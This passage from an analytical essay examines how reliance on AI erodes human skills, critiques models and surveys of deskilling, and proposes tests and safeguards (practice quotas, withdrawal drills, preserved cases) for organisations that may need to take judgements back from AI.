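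The threshold reportedly stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the speed of learning, the speed of forgetting, social pressure and similar settings change. That test did not vary people's starting capability, so a profession whose members are highly skilled when AI arrives might tolerate much better AI than one full of trainees.

### How much practice would help

Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. The table shows the results for an AI with K = 0.9.

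| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the paper, the 20% rule, which requires one day a week without AI, preserves 92% more capability than having no rule. Even with this rule, people who start at about 0.8 lose more than 60% of their capability, which leaves them well below 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule, which requires two days a week without AI, leaves them above that threshold.

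Real people may need less practice than this. In Tatel's review of physical skills, occasional chances to perform a task offset most of the usual monthly loss of accuracy. If judgement behaves the same way, a few hours of practice a week might help more than the simulation suggests. An employer could find out by giving different teams different amounts of practice and testing them all without AI.

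Breakdowns have a similar effect to practice because they also force people to work without the AI. Capability ended at 0.127 with an AI that never failed and at 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that perfect reliability leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. But failures in the simulation do no damage, whereas a hospital that loses its AI without warning may harm patients. Planned practice gives staff the same exercise at a time when somebody can check their work.

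One objection is that people could use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. Overall capability rose slightly when AI was good at only one of the two skills and people spent all the time they saved on the other, but people lost both skills once AI was good at both.

### How the model compares with data

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields: school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. They converted each result into a rate with the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/t, where t is the length of exposure. For example, the 21% relative fall in the Polish colonoscopy study over 12 weeks gives β = 0.02 per week. With one result and one unknown, the formula would fit any decline, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model, as Park and colleagues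 acknowledge.

The formula also treats every gap as lost skill, although the students were still learning the material and the Polish doctors may only have been looking less carefully. None of the four studies measured relearning. Park and colleagues assumed a learning rate α of 1 for these estimates and 0.05 in their simulations, even though this rate determines whether dependence is irreversible.

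Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the capability equation to 102 national scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With only three adjustable constants, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. But using the internet is not the same as handing over mathematics, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. The data also end in 2022, before most students had used a chatbot.

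The test replaces the delegation equation with internet adoption, so even a perfect fit would provide no evidence about the incentive to delegate, the two stable states or the threshold.

The PISA fit gives α = 0.013, which describes how slowly national averages drift from one group of students to the next, not how fast people learn. If this value measured learning and the unit were a year, recovery from zero to 0.5 would take about 350 years, which would support the claim that recovery takes centuries. But every child who takes the test has gone from knowing almost no mathematics to their present level in about ten years of school. The average score in 2003 was 0.64 on Park and colleagues' scale, and reaching that from zero in ten years requires an α of about 0.5, roughly 40 times the fitted value.

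Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". Testing it would take long studies that measure people's skills under different levels of AI capability, and again after the AI is removed.

### When competition prevents a return

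These equations allow a population to agree to give up AI until everyone has relearned the skills they lost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would prevent this. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions AI can make faster and more cheaply loses business to firms that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, and in both cases those who hold out are eventually replaced by others who use AI.

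This differs from the trap in the models because people can be caught in it without losing any skill. An insurer's assessors might practise enough to settle every claim without AI, but at five times the cost of its competitors' systems. The insurer could survive a week's outage, but it couldn't take the work back for good. A practice rule would preserve the assessors' skill but wouldn't change that.

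Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loss that begins before anyone delegates. If students and employers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in training for it. A profession could therefore run short of trainees while its experienced members were still doing all the work, and a test of current staff would not reveal the problem. In Park and colleagues' equations, by contrast, people who delegate nothing always improve.

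Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument is that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, they think, leaders have less reason to listen to the public. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This is reasonable evidence that dependence on citizens makes governments more responsive, but it does not show that people cannot regain the influence they lose.

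They consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that a state that protected people's incomes would make people dependent on it instead. They conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how strong these pressures are or how long people would have to act.

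Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by a technology also organise against it, and the conflict can slow, redirect or reverse its spread. Jedlička somewhat overstates their neglect of resistance, since they give reasons for expecting it to fail. But those reasons don't show that it must fail, and in the models the outcome seems to depend crucially on how strong any opposing force is. Frigerio and colleagues include one such force, the falling value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar things. When it is strong enough, the population no longer gets stuck but settles into a mix of AI users and non-users. Organised resistance might have a similar effect, though nobody has modelled it in this way.

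Regulators can also weaken the competitive pressure by imposing the same rule on everyone. US pilots must have made recent take-offs and landings whichever airline employs them, so no airline can save money by skipping this practice. A professional body could do the same for doctors or benefits assessors. This is much harder between countries, because no regulator can force rival governments to make their officials keep practising.

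## How to tell recoverable from unrecoverable dependence

A particular hospital or benefits office cannot use mathematical models to find out whether it could take a judgement back from AI, because nobody has measured how fast its staff forget and relearn. It has to test its own staff, and it can base the tests on the four requirements for taking a judgement back: awareness of the need, ability, an independent standard, and authority with enough time to use it.

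### Standard, deadline and budget

A dependence is recoverable if people could reach a stated standard of performance without AI, within a stated deadline and budget. An organisation should write down all three before it tests anyone. Otherwise a manager can make a poor result look acceptable by extending the deadline another six months.

Whether dependence is recoverable can depend on how long an organisation can wait for its staff to regain their skills. The Finnish accountants' two-year recovery was quick enough for a firm that could pay consultants in the meantime, but it would have been too slow for one that had to produce correct tax reports within a month and could not afford outside help.

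Dependence on an AI system can be unrecoverable even when each of the system's decisions can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classifies tasks partly by reversibility, meaning how far their effects can be undone. By this definition, drafting an email is reversible and making a financial trade is not. But a firm that lets AI draft all its emails can discard any draft and still end up with nobody who can write a difficult letter to a client.

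A return can fail in three ways:

- It is *impossible* if no amount of time or money would be enough, for example because the evidence needed to judge the cases no longer exists.
- It is *too slow* if people could relearn the work, but only after the deadline or at a cost above the budget.
- It is *never chosen* if people could do the work in time, but whoever would have to order the return prefers to keep the AI or cannot afford to give it up.

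Lost skills are rarely strictly impossible to recover. Doctors once learned to read X-rays without anyone to teach them, and they could do so again if patients' later illnesses showed which readings had been right. Evidence is easier to lose permanently. For example, the Dutch benefits service could not reconstruct its risk model's original selections, and more staff training would not have changed that.

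Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Training helps when the return to human judgement is too slow, but not when price competition stops an insurer from using assessors who still have the skill. A rule requiring every insurer to assess some claims by hand might help in that case, but it would not help an office where nobody can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

### Six tests

| What to test | Measure | Sign of failure |
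|---|---|---|
| Unassisted performance | Accuracy and speed on real cases with the AI off | Results below the standard, or no results at all |
| Relearning speed | Weekly improvement during a trial withdrawal | At this rate, staff would miss the deadline |
| Teachers | Number of people who have done the work unaided and could teach it | Fewer than the retraining plan needs |
| Records | Recent cases that people decided without AI and somebody has checked | None exist, or nobody can tell them from the AI's cases |
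| Authority | Share of the AI's known errors that staff overrode | Staff recognise errors but let them stand |
| Time | Time to notice, decide and relearn, compared with the time available | The total is longer than the time available |

Good results on one test cannot make up for failure on another. A team of excellent caseworkers cannot take over if they need a manager's permission to overrule the system and the manager never gives it.

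### Why one doctor's loss can go unseen

Unassisted performance sounds easy to measure, but a real loss can disappear among the ordinary ups and downs of the work. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of unassisted examinations it needs in each period is

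n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.284 and p₂ is 0.224. This comes to about 820 examinations before the AI arrives and another 820 afterwards.

The 19 Polish doctors each averaged about 42 of the counted examinations in the three months before they got the software. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820 examinations. If the hospital had only 100 examinations from each period, it would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting the fall.

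A department can get an answer within months by pooling its doctors' results. But because patients see individual doctors, it also matters whether any one doctor has lost a great deal, and an average can hide that if several others have lost nothing.

Recorded cases with known answers measure skill more efficiently than real examinations. In most colonoscopies there is no adenoma to find, so most examinations reveal little about the doctor's skill. If a hospital tests doctors on recordings that all contain a growth, about 100 recordings per test are enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 75%. But recordings don't test how well doctors steer the camera, and doctors may look harder when they know they are being tested. A hospital could use recordings to check individuals and real examinations to check the department.

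### How fast people relearn

A single test without AI shows how well people would do on the first day. To find out how long they would need to recover, an organisation has to withdraw the AI from some of them for a few weeks and keep testing them.

Suppose a benefits office must decide 100 claims a day at its required accuracy. In a trial withdrawal, the team manages 40 a day in the first week, 55 in the second and 66 in the third, so the shortfall shrinks by about a quarter each week. If that continues, the team will manage about 86 a day in the sixth week and will not pass 95 until the tenth. The office would pass the test if it had three months to get back to 95, but would fail if it had only six weeks. By the tenth week it would also have a backlog of about 1,100 claims, or 11 days of work at full speed.

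These numbers are invented, and real progress may slow down once people have relearned the easy part. The office should measure difficult claims separately. If staff regain their old speed on simple claims but their accuracy on claims with conflicting medical evidence stays low, the average will overstate the recovery.

The trial also has to last long enough to show a trend. If people have not improved after several weeks, extending the trial is unlikely to help by itself, and the office needs to find out whether they lack teaching or a way to tell when they are wrong.

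### How many teachers are left

People who once did the work unaided leave or retire, and their replacements learn it with AI. If 10% of staff leave each year and no newcomer trains without AI, then after t years the share of staff who have ever done the task unaided is 0.9ᵗ, which is 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty.

In a team of 20, this leaves seven experienced people after ten years, each with about two colleagues to teach. After twenty years, about two remain, each with nine to teach. A small team can also lose all its experienced people by chance. In a team of five, the probability of this is about 12% after ten years and 52% after twenty.

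The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If older staff retire first, the organisation loses the experience sooner. The calculation also counts people who have not done the task unaided for a decade or more, so it overstates how many could teach it now. An organisation should ask each of them to work through a few cases and explain their reasoning before including them in a retraining plan.

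Turnover makes dependence harder to recover from even if nobody forgets anything. An office could test its veterans every year, find no decline and still lose the skill as they leave. It can prevent this fairly cheaply by having newcomers do some of their training without AI.

### Records, authority and time

An office can test its records by asking whether it could assemble 100 recent cases that are representative of its current work, that people decided without seeing an AI's answer, and that somebody has since checked. Older cases count only if the rules and the available evidence have not changed much since.

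A written right to override the AI is weak evidence that caseworkers have real authority over its decisions. Suppose caseworkers overrode the AI twice in last month's 1,000 claims, and checks on a random sample suggest that it got about 50 of the 1,000 wrong. The caseworkers then corrected at most about 4% of the errors. To find out why, the office can give them the claims that the checks found the AI got wrong, without showing its answers. If the caseworkers also get these claims wrong, they lack the skill. If they get them right, they either deferred to the AI or did not feel free to contradict it.

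Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research for an arrangement in which people take the blame for outcomes they cannot really control. A record of what happened to staff who overrode the AI would help show whether an office has one. If those staff had to write long justifications or missed their targets, their colleagues have probably learned not to override it.

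Recovery time includes the time taken to notice a fault as well as the time staff need to relearn the work. If the benefits office checks its AI's decisions every quarter, 13 weeks may pass before anyone notices a fault, followed by ten weeks of relearning. Checking every month would cut the longest delay before noticing by about nine weeks, and would probably cost far less than getting staff to relearn nine weeks faster. Each check would still need to include enough cases for the office to notice the fault.

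### Why asking people is not enough

Surveys are much cheaper than these tests and provide much of what people know about AI dependence. But people's answers about their own dependence can contradict each other even within a single questionnaire. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 US adults aged 18 to 25 agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots, yet their overall scores on existing AI dependence scales were on the "disagree" side.

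This is probably because the scales borrow heavily from addiction research and include questions such as whether people could bear to lose access. The participants meant something more ordinary, such as asking a chatbot first whenever they had a question. One said their coding skills had begun to atrophy because they now spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. That may well be right, but only a coding test could confirm it.

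Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at a German institute four mathematics problems in each of three survey rounds over about six months. Participants could use ChatGPT. The hardest problem was to find the most profitable plan under a set of constraints. On that problem, the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 63.6% in the first round to 93.8% in the last, while the share of correct answers barely changed, from 50.0% to 47.8%.

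The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures seem to cover different groups. The researchers marked 23 answers in the last round and found 11 correct, but they meant the confidence question only for people who had used ChatGPT, and 93.8% fits 15 people out of 16. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 16, at least four of the confident people were wrong. (Elsewhere the paper gives 13.0% as the share of correct answers, which does not match its own count.)

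By contrast, the share of people who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% in the first round to 72.7% in the last. They may have been losing skill or becoming more realistic, but we can't tell which because the study did not test them without ChatGPT. The study was also small, with 21, 36 and 23 people in the three rounds, and some participants changed between rounds.

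Clinicians' worries are similarly hard to interpret. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 88% of US physicians were at least mildly concerned about AI causing skill loss. More were very or somewhat concerned about students and trainees (70%) than about their colleagues (40%) or themselves (28%). Physicians are one another's colleagues, so many may be underestimating their own risk. But some of the difference could be reasonable, since a doctor with many colleagues has more people to worry about.

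Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, is the source of the widely quoted figures that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses are concerned about "deskilling". Its *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) asked about deskilling in general, so a reader could easily take 77% to mean that most doctors fear for their own skills. The American Medical Association's results contradict that reading.

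Worrying about AI does not keep people practising their skills either. In the Wolters Kluwer surveys, the share of doctors who used AI at work several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a later survey in which physicians' use rose sharply despite concerns about accuracy and the effect on newer employees.

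Surveys are still useful for deciding whom to test first. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. A hospital could begin with its less experienced doctors, who have had less time to build skills without AI, but it should not assume that the more experienced ones are safe from losing theirs.

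### What safeguards protect and what they cost

Yuichi Mori, the colonoscopy researcher, told Lenharo there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The comparison below is therefore based mostly on reasoning and on cases of organisations that had to take work back.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unassisted work | Skill, and a supply of independent decisions | Slower work, and worse decisions where AI is better | Protects only what people actually practise |
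| Withdrawal drills | Backup procedures, authority and a realistic estimate of time | Disruption while the AI is off | Usually too rare to keep skills fresh |
| Preserved cases | The independent standard, and material for teaching | Checking, storage and protecting privacy | Go out of date as rules and cases change |
| Outside experts | Access to skills the organisation has lost | A regular fee, or high prices in a crisis | Many clients may need them at once |

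The more time AI saves, the more unassisted work raises the average time per claim. If a claim takes 10 minutes with AI and 50 without, doing 5% of claims unaided raises the average by 20%, from 10 minutes to 12. Doing 1% unaided adds only 4%, but a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day would then do one unaided claim every two or three days. That might produce enough comparison cases but be too little practice to maintain skill on rare, difficult claims. Simulations of practice quotas cannot determine the right share, because nobody has measured the rates they use.

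What people practise matters as much as how often they practise. If a benefits office gave its staff only the simplest claims for practice, they could lose the judgement needed for harder ones, just as pilots who fly by hand while the computer plots the route could lose the ability to navigate.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that systems dividing work between people and AI should occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to AI, just to maintain their skills. For junior staff, the systems would choose tasks at the edge of each person's ability and withdraw the AI's help as that person improves. The researchers also suggest that experts write down their reasons, or list in advance how a judgement might go wrong. They have not tested these ideas. Written reasons would be the easiest of these measures to evade, because staff could ask the AI to write them.

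A withdrawal drill, in which the whole AI system is switched off, can reveal problems that practice cases would not. An experienced caseworker may decide practice claims well, then discover during the drill that the claimants' files are stored in the system. The Irish health service discovered similar problems during a real cyberattack. The organisation should hold its first drill on a quiet day, keep the AI ready to switch back on, and agree beforehand on what would end the exercise. Later drills could be held at less convenient times to better resemble real failures.

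Cases cost little to preserve and are nearly impossible to replace, so an organisation should start by preserving them, even if it has not decided which skills to keep. It should set some aside for testing only, because staff who have trained on a case may remember the answer.

Outside experts are good protection against trouble in a single firm. They are much less useful if a popular AI service fails for a whole industry, because ten consultants cannot help fifty clients in the same week. They may also lose their own skills if they use the same AI, so a client should ask to see the results of work they did without it.

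For most organisations, the best single safeguard is probably to have people decide a random share of real cases without AI. This gives them practice, measures their unassisted performance and produces new comparison cases. An occasional drill would cover what this misses, mainly whether people have access to files and the authority to act.

### When the old skill is not worth restoring

All these safeguards assume that people should be able to do the work. Where AI is clearly better, returning a judgement to people could harm the patients or claimants who depend on it. Even if professionals made the judgement regularly only to maintain their skills, some patients or claimants would get worse decisions.

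Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. At those rates, a hospital that had physicians diagnose 50 of every 1,000 emergency patients without AI would expect about 16 more wrong diagnoses than if the AI had diagnosed them all.

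The study was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The comparison may also be unfair to doctors. TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, according to a Korean news report (박, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). Specialists would probably have done better than 36%. But few hospitals have every kind of specialist on duty at night, and the AI also did far better on the ordinary emergency cases. These limits make the size of the AI's advantage uncertain but give little reason to think it would vanish.

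A hospital can avoid some of the harm by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, and doing both before anyone treats the patient. The doctors get practice, the hospital gets an independent record, and the patient still benefits from the AI. This takes more time and is not a complete test of working alone, since doctors know that help is coming. It also works only when the patient can wait for both opinions.

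The objection is strong enough that organisations should let some skills go. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that awareness of deskilling might lead people to consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource. To decide, a hospital needs to ask what it would still want from people if the AI made better diagnoses than they did. It would probably still want them to serve as a fallback, do some checking, and decide what counts as a good outcome.

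A fallback does not have to match the AI, or even the doctors' old performance. If the system is down for a day, doctors need to recognise patients in immediate danger, keep them stable and know where to send the others. These skills are fewer and easier to practise than those needed to diagnose rare diseases. Reference materials may also help. 박 reports that physicians diagnosed 36% of the hard cases correctly with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. For some tasks, a second AI system from another supplier may be a better fallback than an unpractised person, but it would not have helped in the Irish attack, when the health service switched off everything.

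Checking an AI's diagnoses requires different skills from making them. Suppose a physician who is right 36% of the time independently diagnoses the same hard cases as an AI that is right 83% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, then when only one of them is right, it will be the AI about nine times out of ten. A physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would make the final diagnoses much less accurate. Evidence independent of both diagnoses, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness, provides a better check. The hospital therefore needs staff who can collect and interpret that evidence and notice when the AI's error rate is rising, even if none of them can diagnose as well as the AI.

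Somebody also has to decide what the system should aim for. Chin and colleagues include choosing goals in their definition of control, and they do not think people need to control the AI itself to keep control of what they care about. MAI-DxO weighs the expected value of each test against its cost. However accurate it is, people still have to decide how much money or discomfort a more certain diagnosis is worth, and a frail patient may reasonably refuse a painful test that a younger one would accept. Doctors who have only ever approved the AI's recommendations may get little practice at discussing these choices with patients, so the hospital should maintain this skill and observe it directly.

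If a skill serves none of these purposes, the hospital can stop paying to preserve it, but should keep the old cases. The hospital should also record who made the decision and set a date to review it, because a change in the AI's price, supplier or reliability could make the skill valuable again.
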